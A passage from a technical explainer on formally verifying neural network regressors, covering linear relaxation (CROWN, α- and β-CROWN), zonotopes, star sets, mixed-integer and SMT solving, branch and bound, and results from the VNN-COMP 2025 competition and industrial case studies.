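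f ≤ z₁ − 3·0 + 0.625z₃ + 0.1875 = 0.375x₁ + 1.625x₂ + 0.1875.

At (0.9, 1.0) this equals 2.15, and it can rise by at most 0.2 × (0.375 + 1.625) = 0.4, so the output is at most 2.55. The computed range, [0.7, 2.55], is tighter than IBP's at both ends.

The improvement comes from cancellation. In the upper bound, x₁ raises the first neuron and lowers the third, and the substitution combines the two effects into a single coefficient of 0.375. IBP adds the worst case of each effect, as if x₁ could take a different value for each neuron.

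In a deeper network, the method works backwards from the output, replacing the ReLUs with lines one layer at a time until the bounds depend only on the inputs. The lines for each hidden neuron depend on its limits l and u, so the method first finds those limits by running the same procedure on each neuron in turn, as if it were the output. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give the total computation as proportional to m²n³. In 2018, their program took about a minute on one processor core to certify a radius for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

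### The difference from a tangent line

The linear analysis in the second section also replaced the network with a linear function, the tangent 2x₂, but its predicted range of [1.6, 2.4] excludes the network's outputs below 1.6.

The tangent equals the network's output at the centre of the square but has no term for its error elsewhere. The relaxation's two linear bounds are less accurate at the centre, giving 1.55 and 2.15 for a true output of 2.0, but their constants are set so that the output lies between them everywhere in the square. The relaxation uses the whole range of each neuron's input, including the part beyond the activation function's corner at zero, whereas the tangent uses only the slope at the centre.

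The lines are valid only for the perturbation set that produced them. A larger ε changes l and u, which changes the lines, so an analyst can't compute the bounds once and scale them up.

### Optimising the slopes

CROWN sets α separately for each neuron by choosing the line closest to the ReLU, but that line doesn't always give the best output bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by following the gradient of the bound, a method usually called α-CROWN. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the user can stop the optimisation at any point and still have a guarantee.

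In the example, only the third neuron's slope affects the lower bound. Leaving α open gives

f ≥ −(0.125 + α)x₁ + (2.125 + α)x₂ − 0.5625.

The right-hand side is smallest at (1.1, 0.8), where it equals 1.0 − 0.3α. CROWN's choice of α = 1 gave 0.7. Lowering α to 0 raises the bound to 1.0, the true minimum.

The upper bound depends on the second neuron's slope, α. For small α, the bound is 2.55 + 0.3α, and it keeps growing for larger α. The best value is α = 0, which CROWN already used, so the bound stays at 2.55.

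The remaining error of 0.15 comes from the chord above the third neuron. The upper bound peaks at (1.1, 1.2), where z₃ = 0.1 and the ReLU outputs 0.1, but the chord gives 0.25. No choice of α changes the chord. The chord and the lines z and 0 form a triangle around the ReLU, and linear programming can find the best output bound that these triangles allow. Xu and colleagues point out that optimal slopes give the same bound as the linear program when both use the same limits l and u. Improving on 2.55 in the example means considering more than one neuron together or treating positive and negative values of z₃ separately.

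The range is now [1.0, 2.55]. The largest distance from 2.0 within this range is 1.0, which equals the deviation that PGD found, so the worst-case deviation is exactly 1.0. This proves the requirement for δ = 1.0. The network also meets the one-sided requirement that the output rise by at most 0.5, but these bounds do not prove it because their upper limit allows a rise of 0.55.

Zhang and colleagues use binary search to find the largest radius that a method can certify. The last column of the table below gives that radius for the example network with δ = 0.5.

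| Method | Output range at ε = 0.2 | Largest ε proved for δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 0 to 4.0 | 0.050 |
| Largest local gradient norm | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0.083 |
| Interval propagation | 0.6 to 2.8 | 0.087 |
| CROWN | 0.7 to 2.55 | 0.100 |
| α-CROWN | 1.0 to 2.55 | 0.113 |
| Exact | 1.0 to 2.4 | 0.117 |

An engineer using this column to choose sensors would have to buy ones more than twice as accurate as necessary with the first method, but only about 3% more accurate than necessary with α-CROWN.

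### Zonotopes and star sets

Another way to remember shared inputs is to carry them forward through the network as symbols. In the example, write the inputs as x₁ = 0.9 + 0.2e₁ and x₂ = 1.0 + 0.2e₂, where e₁ and e₂ can be anything from −1 to 1. The hidden neurons then receive

- z₁ = 1.9 + 0.2e₁ + 0.2e₂
- z₂ = −0.1 + 0.2e₁ − 0.2e₂
- z₃ = 0.1 − 0.2e₁ + 0.2e₂

A set of this form, a centre plus fixed directions multiplied by independent symbols between −1 and 1, is called a zonotope. An affine map turns a zonotope into exactly another zonotope. Because the image under an unstable ReLU is generally not a zonotope, the usual method encloses the ReLU's graph between two parallel lines, the chord and the line through the origin with the same slope, and adds a new symbol for the position between them. For the second neuron, the enclosure is 0.375z₂ + 0.09375 + 0.09375e₃, where e₃ is the new symbol.

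After the same step for the third neuron, the output is about

1.89 − 0.15e₁ + 0.55e₂ − 0.28e₃ + 0.09e₄.

Adding up the absolute values of the coefficients gives a range of [0.81, 2.96]. The lower bound is tighter than CROWN's, but the upper bound is looser than IBP's, so tracking dependence does not guarantee a tighter result. Keeping the set a zonotope requires parallel lines, which can loosen the bounds.

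The range is the same as for a linear relaxation that uses one slope for both lines. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, use that version because a single set of coefficients then serves for both bounds. Their system lets the owner of a network and the owner of an input compute the bounds together without revealing the weights or the input to each other. For the example, the shared-slope version proves that

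−0.75x₁ + 2.75x₂ − 0.5625 ≤ f ≤ −0.75x₁ + 2.75x₂ + 0.1875,

which is a linear model with a proved margin, as in the LinearizeNN benchmark.

Star sets relax the rule that the symbols are independent. Pal and Johnson define a star by a centre, a list of directions and a predicate, which is a condition on the symbols. When the predicate is a list of linear inequalities, it can describe the whole triangle around an unstable ReLU, not just a parallel band. Finding the output range then requires linear programming, which is slower. On the example, a star set gives [1.0, 2.55], the same as α-CROWN. Star sets can also be exact if the tool splits each star in two at every unstable neuron, but the number of stars can then double each time. Pal and Johnson's autoencoder analysis sends a star through the network layer by layer and splits it this way.

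All three approaches are in current use. In the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues report, the winner, α,β-CROWN, was based on linear bounds. PyRAT and CORA, which came third and fourth, used zonotopes, while NNV and nnenum used star sets. NNV starts with a coarse star approximation. If that isn't enough for a proof, it tries a tighter one and finally, where possible, the exact version. The tools also use different hardware and split cases differently, so the ranking is weak evidence about which shape is best.

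### Relaxing sigmoid and tanh

The same approach works for any activation function that fits between two lines. Sigmoid and tanh are both S-shaped, bending upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. Zhang and colleagues handle three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the curve bends downwards over the whole interval. The chord lies below it, and any tangent lies above it.
- If u ≤ 0, the chord lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it.
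- If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at a point where z ≥ 0. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve where z ≤ 0. A binary search finds the two points of contact. If a point would fall outside the interval, the chord takes that line's place.

For a tanh neuron with an input between −0.5 and 0.3, the third case gives approximately

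0.978z − 0.002 ≤ tanh(z) ≤ 0.943z + 0.009.

These lines are never more than 0.03 apart. For a ReLU with the same input range, the chord is 0.19 above the corner.

For the tanh version of the example network, linear relaxation proves that the worst-case deviation is at most 1.58. The true value is 1.56, and the curvature bound in the second section gave 1.90. The relaxation bound is tight because tanh is almost straight over such short ranges. In Zhang and colleagues' timings, computing bounds for tanh, sigmoid or arctan networks took only 16% to 40% longer than for ReLU networks of the same size.

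### Why bounds get looser

The chord's largest error is at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). For an interval from −r to r, this is r/2, so the error grows in proportion to the interval's width. In the example network, the chord error for each unstable neuron rises from 0.075 at ε = 0.1 to 0.19 at ε = 0.2 and 0.39 at ε = 0.4.

| ε | Exact | IBP | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
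| 0.1 | 1.6 to 2.2 | 1.4 to 2.4 | 1.5 to 2.25 | 1.575 to 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 to 2.4 | 0.6 to 2.8 | 0.7 to 2.55 | 1.0 to 2.55 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 to 2.8 | −1.0 to 3.6 | −0.9 to 3.15 | −0.2 to 3.15 |

At ε = 0.05 no neuron is unstable, so linear relaxation is exact. IBP's bounds are still too wide, because the dependency problem also affects stable neurons. Every neuron that becomes unstable adds a chord error, multiplied by the size of its effect on the output. In CROWN's lower bound for the example, the weight of −3 increases the second neuron's error from 0.1875 to as much as 0.5625. The errors from different neurons add up even if no single input could produce all of them at once.

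**With depth.** The limits l and u for a later layer depend on approximations in the earlier ones. If they are too wide, the chords in the later layer are too high, and some stable neurons may look unstable. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, give an example with two hidden layers that is small enough to follow by hand:

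- First layer: a₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(4x₂ − 3x₁)
- Second layer: b₁ = ReLU(4a₁ − 2a₂) and b₂ = ReLU(2a₁ + a₂)
- Output: b₂ − 2b₁

When each input can move by up to 2 from the point (0, 1), the exact output range is about [−33, 18.9]. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives bounds of [−56, 32], and CROWN with every α set to 0 gives tighter bounds of [−42, 24.3].

Much of the error in the lower bound comes from one hidden neuron. IBP puts the input to b₁ between −36 and 28, but its true maximum is 22. Replacing 28 with 22 and changing nothing else would raise the lower bound on the output from −42 to −34.6.

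This example also shows why α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than linear programming in deep networks. A linear program that keeps IBP's limits for b₁ fixed cannot prove a lower bound above −40.7. Xu and colleagues optimise the slopes for the hidden neurons' limits as well as for the output, which in this network lowers the upper limit for b₁ from 28 to 24.5 and raises the output bound to −36.75.

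Marzari and colleagues instead estimate each hidden neuron's limits by random sampling. On image classifiers, the method certified radii up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods. However, sampling usually misses the extremes, so the results are not proven and hold only with a stated confidence, which was at least 99% in their experiments.

How easy a network is to bound depends on its training as well as its size. Two networks with the same layers can have very different weights and numbers of unstable neurons, so a developer can make a network easier to bound by including the bounds in the training loss.

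### Intervals in surrogates of physical systems

Engineers often replace a slow simulation with a neural network, called a surrogate, and then need to know how uncertain inputs affect its output. The standard way to find the output interval is to run two optimisations, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether networks could produce the interval directly. They used three problems:

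- a noisy one-dimensional curve;
- the Poisson equation in one dimension, with a random forcing function given at 100 points;
- Darcy flow, which describes fluid moving through a porous material, in two dimensions.

In the cases chosen for the two physical problems, the ends of the input interval produce the ends of the output interval, so the correct answer was easy to calculate.

The study compared several kinds of network. The "naive" one takes the lower and upper input limits as ordinary inputs and predicts two output limits, with no guarantee that they contain every possible output. Others computed the limits with interval bound propagation (IBP) or CROWN and were trained to make these limits match the true intervals. The "midpoint" versions were trained to match only the middle of each interval, with no constraint on its width. Another type used intervals as weights.

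The table gives the results for the largest training sets (100, 500 and 750 examples). The first number in each cell is the average width of the computed interval relative to the true one, and the second is the average share of the true interval that the computed interval covered.

| Method | Curve | Poisson | Darcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.01 / 91% | 1.02 / 89% | 1.04 / 80% |
| IBP | 0.93 / 81% | 2.07 / 69% | 1.56 / 93% |
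| CROWN | 0.73 / 67% | 1.08 / 90% | 1.52 / 94% |
| Interval weights | 1.04 / 93% | 1.02 / 93% | 1.11 / 72% |
| IBP, midpoint | 2.87 / 99.8% | 12.5 / 100% | 1.85 / 97% |
| CROWN, midpoint | 0.56 / 55% | 2.17 / 97% | 1.85 / 98% |
| Optimisation | 0.45 / 45% | – | – |

CROWN's bounds are valid even though their coverage is 67%, because they contain every output of the network for the given inputs. The network itself can be wrong about the physical system, which can lower coverage. The optimisation baseline had the same problem. Faza and colleagues trained its surrogate on the centres of the intervals, so it did not account for the noise that widened the true intervals.

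The midpoint rows come closest to bounding an ordinary regressor, because training did not control the width. On the Poisson problem, IBP's intervals were 12.5 times as wide as the true ones and CROWN's were 2.2 times as wide. On Darcy flow, the two methods' intervals were equally wide. Faza and colleagues were unsure why the methods' relative performance differed between problems. Depth may be part of the reason, because the uncertain inputs passed through a branch of the network with four hidden layers in the Poisson case and only one in the Darcy case.

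The direct methods were far faster than optimisation. On the curve, IBP took about 0.001 seconds and CROWN about 0.02 seconds, while optimisation took about 217 seconds. The programs used different software libraries, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the libraries alone can't explain such a large difference. Faza and colleagues didn't run the optimisation on the physical problems because it would have needed two searches for every point in every output.

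Simulations normally produce single values, not intervals, so Faza and colleagues also tried building training intervals from groups of nearby data points. On the Poisson problem, some of the IBP and interval-weight networks failed to train, which they attribute to the dependency problem. The midpoint version of CROWN gave the best results there, with intervals 1.19 times the true width that covered 86% of the true range. On Darcy flow, the midpoint version of IBP did best, with intervals 1.64 times the true width that covered 95% of the true range.

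## Getting an exact answer

On the square of radius 0.2 around (0.9, 1.0), the example network's true maximum output is 2.4, so the output never exceeds 2.5, but the methods described so far cannot prove this. Gradient search finds no output above 2.4, but that doesn't prove that none exists. The best linear relaxation proves only that the output is at most 2.55.

The methods below close such gaps by splitting the problem into cases. They are sound, so they never report a false property as proved. They are also complete, so given enough time they always prove or refute the property. Both guarantees assume exact arithmetic.

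### One split and a multiplier

The network's second neuron receives x₁ − x₂ and its third receives x₂ − x₁, so the sign of x₁ − x₂ determines the state of both.

If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second neuron is off and the third is on. The network equals 2x₂, which is at most 2.4.

If x₁ ≥ x₂, the states are reversed and the network equals 4x₂ − 2x₁. Over the whole square this formula reaches 3.4, at (0.7, 1.2), which is worse than the bound before the split. But (0.7, 1.2) doesn't belong to this case, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ there. The bound has to take the condition x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 into account. One way is to multiply x₁ − x₂ by a number β ≥ 0 and add the result. The added term is never negative in this case, so

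f ≤ 4x₂ − 2x₁ + β(x₁ − x₂) = (β − 2)x₁ + (4 − β)x₂.

| β | Upper bound over the square |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 2.8 |

At β = 4 the x₂ terms cancel and leave 2x₁, which is at most 2.2. This is the exact maximum for this case because the network outputs 2.2 at (1.1, 1.1). Together the two cases prove that the output never exceeds 2.4.

This is the idea behind β-CROWN, the source of the β in the name of the verifier α,β-CROWN. In a larger network, the verifier gives each split neuron its own multiplier and carries it through the backward substitution. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the multipliers by following the gradient, as it does with the slopes α, and stop at any time. In our example, any β from 1.8 to 5 proves the limit of 2.5.

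### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode a ReLU network this way, give each unstable neuron a binary variable s, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, four constraints make its output y equal to ReLU(z):

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
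- y ≤ u·s
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

With s = 1, the constraints y ≥ z and y ≤ z leave only y = z. With s = 0, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 leave only y = 0. The first neuron in the example is always on and needs no binary variable, so the full program is:

```
maximise   x1 + x2 - 3*y2 + y3

subject to 0.7 <= x1 <= 1.1
           0.8 <= x2 <= 1.2

           y2 >= 0          y2 <= 0.3*s2
           y2 >= x1 - x2    y2 <= x1 - x2 + 0.5*(1 - s2)

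           y3 >= 0          y3 <= 0.5*s3
           y3 >= x2 - x1    y3 <= x2 - x1 + 0.3*(1 - s3)

           s2, s3 are 0 or 1
```

A solver usually starts by letting s₂ and s₃ take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then describe the triangle around each ReLU, so the first bound is again 2.55. At that solution s₃ = 0.5, but s₃ must be 0 or 1, so the solver tries both values. The maximum is 2.4 with s₃ = 1 and 2.2 with s₃ = 0. Minimising gives 1.0.

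The limits l and u affect the speed. If the user enters −10 and 10 for the third neuron, the final answer is still correct, but the first bound rises from 2.55 to 7.35, and a larger network with limits this wide would need many more splits. Limits that are too narrow are worse, because they exclude real inputs and can produce a false proof. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks and takes the limits from α-CROWN.

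This encoding is convenient when a network is small and the user wants the worst case itself rather than a yes-or-no answer. It also accepts extra linear constraints on the inputs, such as a known link between two sensors. General-purpose solvers become very slow on large networks.

### SMT solving

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers decide whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues used on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function that relates them.

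Suppose we ask whether the example network can reach 2.5. The solver might first try the input (1.0, 1.2), with an output of 0.3 for the third neuron. The total is 2.2 + 0.3 = 2.5, so all the linear conditions hold, but the third neuron receives 0.2 and can't output 0.3. Lowering its output to 0.2 reduces the total to 2.4. Moving x₁ to 0.9 instead raises the third neuron's input to 0.3 but lowers the first neuron to 2.1, so the total is again 2.4. After several failed repairs of the same neuron, the solver splits on it. Neither case has a solution, so the output never reaches 2.5.

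Delaying splits helps because many neurons never need one. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also computes linear relaxations to fix as many neurons as possible in the active or inactive state before splitting.

SMT solvers can learn from failed cases too. If a solver has fixed the states of ten neurons and finds a contradiction that involves only two of them, it can rule out that pair of states in the rest of the search. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) explains how Marabou finds the neurons responsible. Marabou looks for multipliers that combine the constraints into an impossible statement, much as β = 4 did above, and keeps only the decisions that the contradiction depends on. NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, also combines this kind of learning with bounds on the neurons.

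SMT is well suited to requirements with many logical conditions, such as the if-then properties of the remaining-life benchmark. Marabou runs on ordinary processors, which makes it accessible but puts it at a disadvantage against tools that bound thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

### Branch and bound over neurons

Branch and bound combines case splitting with the fast bounds from the previous section. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the standard version, which works roughly as follows:

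1. Put the whole problem in a queue.
2. Take a problem from the queue and bound the output.
3. If the bound meets the requirement, discard the problem.
4. Otherwise, run the network on the input that the bound suggests is worst. If it breaks the requirement, stop and report a counterexample.
5. If it does not, choose an unstable neuron and put the "on" and "off" cases in the queue.

The requirement holds if the queue becomes empty. The search must end, because once every unstable neuron is fixed, the network is linear and linear programming can solve the case exactly. The search rarely has to check all of these cases, because a single bound can discard many of them at once.

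A split usually tightens the bound, but not always, as with the 3.4 above. Ren and colleagues recorded α,β-CROWN's searches on five image classifiers. For four of them, the bound never got worse along at least 97% of the paths from the whole problem to a final case. For the fifth, this was true of 72% of paths, though most of the setbacks were brief. Because the bounds mostly improve, their method splits several neurons at once without computing the bounds in between, and backtracks if it has split too many. This reduced the average time by 17% to 30%.

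When a counterexample exists, the order of the queue affects how soon the search finds it. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and one output, which must be at least −2.5. The first bound misses the requirement by 2.1, and after one split the two cases miss it by 1.8 and 2.0. A search that takes cases in order of arrival splits both, while one that starts with the case missing by 2.0 finds a real counterexample two bounding steps sooner. On image classifiers, the paper's ordering made verification up to 80 times faster.

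That figure is the best case, and most of the gain came from networks that failed their requirement. The gain is small for networks that meet it, because the tool has to close every case whatever the order. Many failures are also found before branch and bound starts, as in Davis and Wu's tests of α,β-CROWN, where a gradient attack found every counterexample.

### Choosing which neuron to split

Some tools bound each neuron separately and may not notice that the second and third neurons in the example always have opposite states. For such a tool, the choice between them matters:

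| Neuron split | Upper bound if on | Upper bound if off |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 2.39 | 2.55 |
| Third | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Splitting on the third neuron proves the limit of 2.5 immediately. Splitting on the second instead leaves the "off" case undecided, because the chord above the third neuron, which caused the problem, is still there.

Most tools choose with a quick score based on each neuron's limits and its effect on the output. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try out several candidates before committing to one. In their Marabou version:

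1. A cheap score selects ten candidate neurons.
2. The tool simulates splitting on each candidate, followed by a further split in each case.
3. It counts how many other neurons become stable in the resulting cases.
4. It splits on the candidate with the best score.

If one case fixes *a* neurons and the other fixes *b*, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). This favours balanced splits. Fixing five neurons in each case scores 2.3, whereas fixing nine in one and one in the other scores 0.8. Simulation takes a lot of computation, so the tool uses it only for the first five levels of the search, where a bad choice affects the most cases.

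The headline result, up to 57% more solved problems, comes from NAP, a set of 235 problems about patterns of active neurons. Marabou went from solving 30 of them to solving 47, though with other settings it solved as few as 36. On 120 problems from NN4Sys, which is more relevant here because its networks are regressors, lookahead raised the number solved from 82 to 94 with one basic scoring rule and left it at 80 with another. On 500 handwritten-digit problems, the change ranged from three fewer solved to eleven more.

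The benefit of lookahead depends on how hard the problem is. It cut the time for one learned database index from 538 to 66 seconds, but raised the time for an easy NAP problem from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds. In α,β-CROWN, which already simulated one split ahead, lookahead solved at most one more problem per benchmark, though it cut the average time by 4% to 22%.

Davis and Wu use the same simulations to collect facts about the network. Before the search, their method fixes each unstable neuron on and then off, and records which other neurons each setting determines. In the example, it could find that if the second neuron is on, the third is off, and the reverse, so splitting on either would be equally good. The method also uses these facts to shorten the lists of decisions that the tool learns from failed cases, since a shorter list rules out more of the search.

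This raised the number of properties that Marabou proved from 99 to 124 on the collision-avoidance networks and from 102 to 137 on handwritten digits. On a set of sentence classifiers, Marabou proved 24 more properties but found 21 fewer counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, the strongest tool, again gained the least, proving one to four more properties per benchmark.

### Branch and bound over inputs

A tool can also split the perturbation set into smaller boxes. Each box gives the neurons narrower input ranges, which lowers the chords and makes some neurons stable. In the example, cutting the square in half at x₂ = 1.0 gives these upper bounds:

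- For x₂ from 0.8 to 1.0, the output is at most 2.2.
- For x₂ from 1.0 to 1.2, it is at most 2.47.

Both are below 2.5, so one cut is enough. A second cut at x₂ = 1.1 gives the exact maximum, because x₂ is never less than x₁ in the top box, so no neuron is unstable there and the network equals 2x₂.

Cutting x₁ in half instead gives bounds of 2.43 and 2.5, which leaves no margin. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes a rule that uses the linear bound to choose which input to cut. The upper bound for the whole square was 0.375x₁ + 1.625x₂ + 0.1875. Both inputs have the same range, so the rule would cut x₂, which has the larger coefficient. The tutorial often favors this rule but notes that it does not always help.

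Sometimes a tool can shrink a box without splitting it. By the same linear bound, an output above 2.5 would require

0.375x₁ + 1.625x₂ > 2.3125.

Within the square this is possible only if x₂ is above 1.169 and x₁ is above 0.966. In that small corner x₂ is always greater than x₁, so the network equals 2x₂ and cannot exceed 2.4. This settles the question without a split. Kaulen and colleagues describe Clip-and-Verify, a new part of α,β-CROWN that removes parts of boxes in this way. It cut the total time by more than half on one set of control problems.

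Input splitting works for any network that the tool can bound, whatever its depth or activation functions, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If every input needs halving three times, four inputs give 4,096 boxes and 20 inputs give about 10¹⁸. Input splitting can also fail to finish if the true maximum exactly equals the limit, because the bound may approach the limit forever without reaching it. Splitting on neurons avoids this problem in ReLU networks.

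Many tools offer both kinds of splitting. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, and CORA splits both at the same time.

### Finding the worst-case deviation

Finding the worst-case deviation requires two optimisations for each output, one for its highest value and one for its lowest. In the example, the highest value is 2.4 and the lowest is 1.0, which confirms the worst-case deviation of 1.0.

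An optimisation is useful even if it runs out of time, because at every stage the tool has the largest output found so far and an upper bound on the output. The true maximum lies between the two, so an engineer can stop as soon as the gap is too small to matter.

With a tool that returns only yes or no, the user can repeatedly halve the interval containing the maximum, as described earlier for δ. A narrower starting interval requires fewer queries. Gradient search and α-CROWN have already placed the example's maximum between 2.4 and 2.55, so four queries reduce the uncertainty to less than 0.01.

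Queries close to the true maximum take the most work. In the example, a limit of 2.6 needs no split, 2.5 needs one cut of x₂ and 2.4 needs two. Most of the time in halving therefore goes to the last few queries. A tool could avoid some of this work by reusing facts it has already derived about the neurons, because they depend on the network and the perturbation set but not on δ. Davis and Wu suggest this as a future improvement.

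### Smooth activation functions

Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two straight pieces and no approximation error, but a tanh curve remains curved however often a tool splits it. For example, if a tanh neuron's input lies between −0.5 and 0.3, the two lines from the previous section are up to 0.03 apart. After a split at zero, each part can have its own pair of enclosing parallel lines, with a gap of 0.014 on the left and 0.003 on the right.

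For a smooth function, halving an interval reduces the gap to about a quarter, so a few splits are often enough. A tool can then prove or refute any limit that does not equal the true maximum, and it can find the worst-case deviation to any chosen accuracy. In general, it can't compute the exact value, which it can do for a ReLU network.

The encodings for mixed-integer programming and Reluplex require a piecewise-linear network. A user could replace tanh with a piecewise-linear function, but a proof would then apply only to the replacement unless it also accounted for the approximation error. Branch and bound adapts more easily to other non-linear functions. GenBaB, an extension of α,β-CROWN, splits sigmoid, sine and others as well as ReLU.

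### Results from the 2025 competition

The VNN-COMP 2025 competition compared these methods by running seven tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem had a time limit, and the limits within one benchmark added up to at most six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and an undecided problem scored zero. Tools got no bonus for speed. The organisers rescaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100, then added up each tool's scores across the 16 benchmarks in the main track.

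| Tool | Score | Benchmarks entered |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 16 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 16 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 15 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 14 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 15 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 9 |

The maximum total score was 1,600. α,β-CROWN lost nearly all of its points on one set of image classifiers, where NNV reported more proofs. Skipping benchmarks lowers a tool's total, so NNV finished ahead of nnenum even though NNV averaged 53 points on the benchmarks it entered and nnenum averaged 67.

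Most of the benchmarks concern classifiers, so the individual results are more useful to an engineer with a regressor. The next table shows how many problems each tool solved on six regression benchmarks. It leaves out SobolBox, which counts a failed search as a proof. Two of the benchmarks have not been described yet. In cGAN, one network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance and another estimates the distance from the image. The estimate must be close to the requested distance. In TLLVerifyBench, the tool checks whether the output of a network with two inputs stays above or below a random limit.

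| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | nnenum | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining useful life | 400–800 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 41 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 18 | 17 |
| cGAN | 5 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | – | 17 | 16 |
| NN4Sys | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 120 | 40 | – | 22 | 17 |
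| ml4acopf (power flow) | 22–402 | 69 | 63 | – | 39 | – | – | 17 |

α,β-CROWN solved everything except six of the power-flow problems, whose networks include sigmoid, quadratic and trigonometric functions. On the first four benchmarks several tools got full marks, so the choice of tool hardly matters there. The differences on NN4Sys are much larger, perhaps partly because some of its networks have complicated internal structures that not every tool handles well.

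Progress on the collision-avoidance networks has been fast. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Davis and Wu's improved version of Marabou left 15 of its 163 problems on these networks undecided after 20 minutes, though it used only four processor cores.

Scores depend on the best tool in each benchmark that year, so the figures above can't be directly compared with those Ladner and colleagues report for the 2026 edition.

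### What makes an exact answer affordable

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. PyRAT solved all 62 problems on the remaining-life networks, which have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. It solved only 59 of 100 problems in SAT ReLU, a benchmark whose networks have at most 35,000 parameters but encode random 3-SAT formulas like those in the hardness proof. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 problems, including those with formulas of up to 100 variables.

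Having few inputs that vary helps most, because input splitting then remains possible even if many neurons are unstable. The remaining-life networks have hundreds of inputs, but their robustness properties let only a few of them change. LinearizeNN has few inputs by design, because its image generator replaces the camera's pixels with four inputs. An engineer can sometimes reduce the number of varying inputs by describing a disturbance with a few numbers, such as one shared calibration error for a group of sensors, provided those numbers cover every error that matters.

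A small ε keeps neurons stable. The example needs no splits at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.2 it has two unstable neurons, but their states are linked, so one split is enough. In a large network, a small increase in ε can make dozens of neurons unstable. A single run of a bounding method is enough to count them. Ten unstable neurons mean solving at most 1,024 linear problems. With several hundred, the running time depends on how early the bounds can discard cases, which is hard to predict without trying.

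The time needed for verification also depends on the tolerance δ. A loose bound is enough for a proof when δ is much larger than the true worst-case deviation. When δ is much smaller, a gradient search usually finds a counterexample. Verification takes longest when the worst-case deviation is just below δ. In that case, an engineer who can accept a slightly larger δ may get a proof in seconds instead of hours.

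## Complete assessments of real regressors

A complete assessment gives each test input one of three verdicts: proved, refuted, or undecided within the time limit. Three studies from before 2025 assessed networks built for practical use. Airbus reached a verdict on every test input for its aircraft-stress networks. A study of stream temperatures computed upper bounds on the deviation but did not establish how tight they were. A robot-car study did not prove robustness for any input, although it had trained a network specifically to meet the requirement.

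| | Aircraft stress (2024) | Stream temperature (2021) | Path centre (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 216 loads | up to 21 | 12,544 pixels |
| Outputs | 81 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU neurons | 330 | 15 to 90 | about 16,000 |
| Attack | on every test input | none near the test inputs | during training |
| Bounds | CROWN | DeepPoly | NNV |
| Exact method | mixed-integer solver | none | no usable result |

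### Attack, then bounds, then a solver

Airbus engineers used to check their stress networks by random sampling around each input, which was slow and incomplete because all 216 loads can vary at once. Ducoffe and colleagues replaced this with three steps:

1. A PGD attack of 20 steps tries to push each of the 81 stresses outside its bow-tie limits, once upwards and once downwards.
2. CROWN bounds the outputs for the inputs that survived the attack.
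3. A mixed-integer solver decides the rest, with a limit of 300 seconds per input.

(The paper's related-work section swaps the words "complete" and "incomplete", so a reader who starts there will get the roles of CROWN and the solver backwards.)

They trained five networks with the same layers for between 2 and 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The table shows the results for two of these networks on 1,000 test inputs.

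| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the solver | 4 | 23 |
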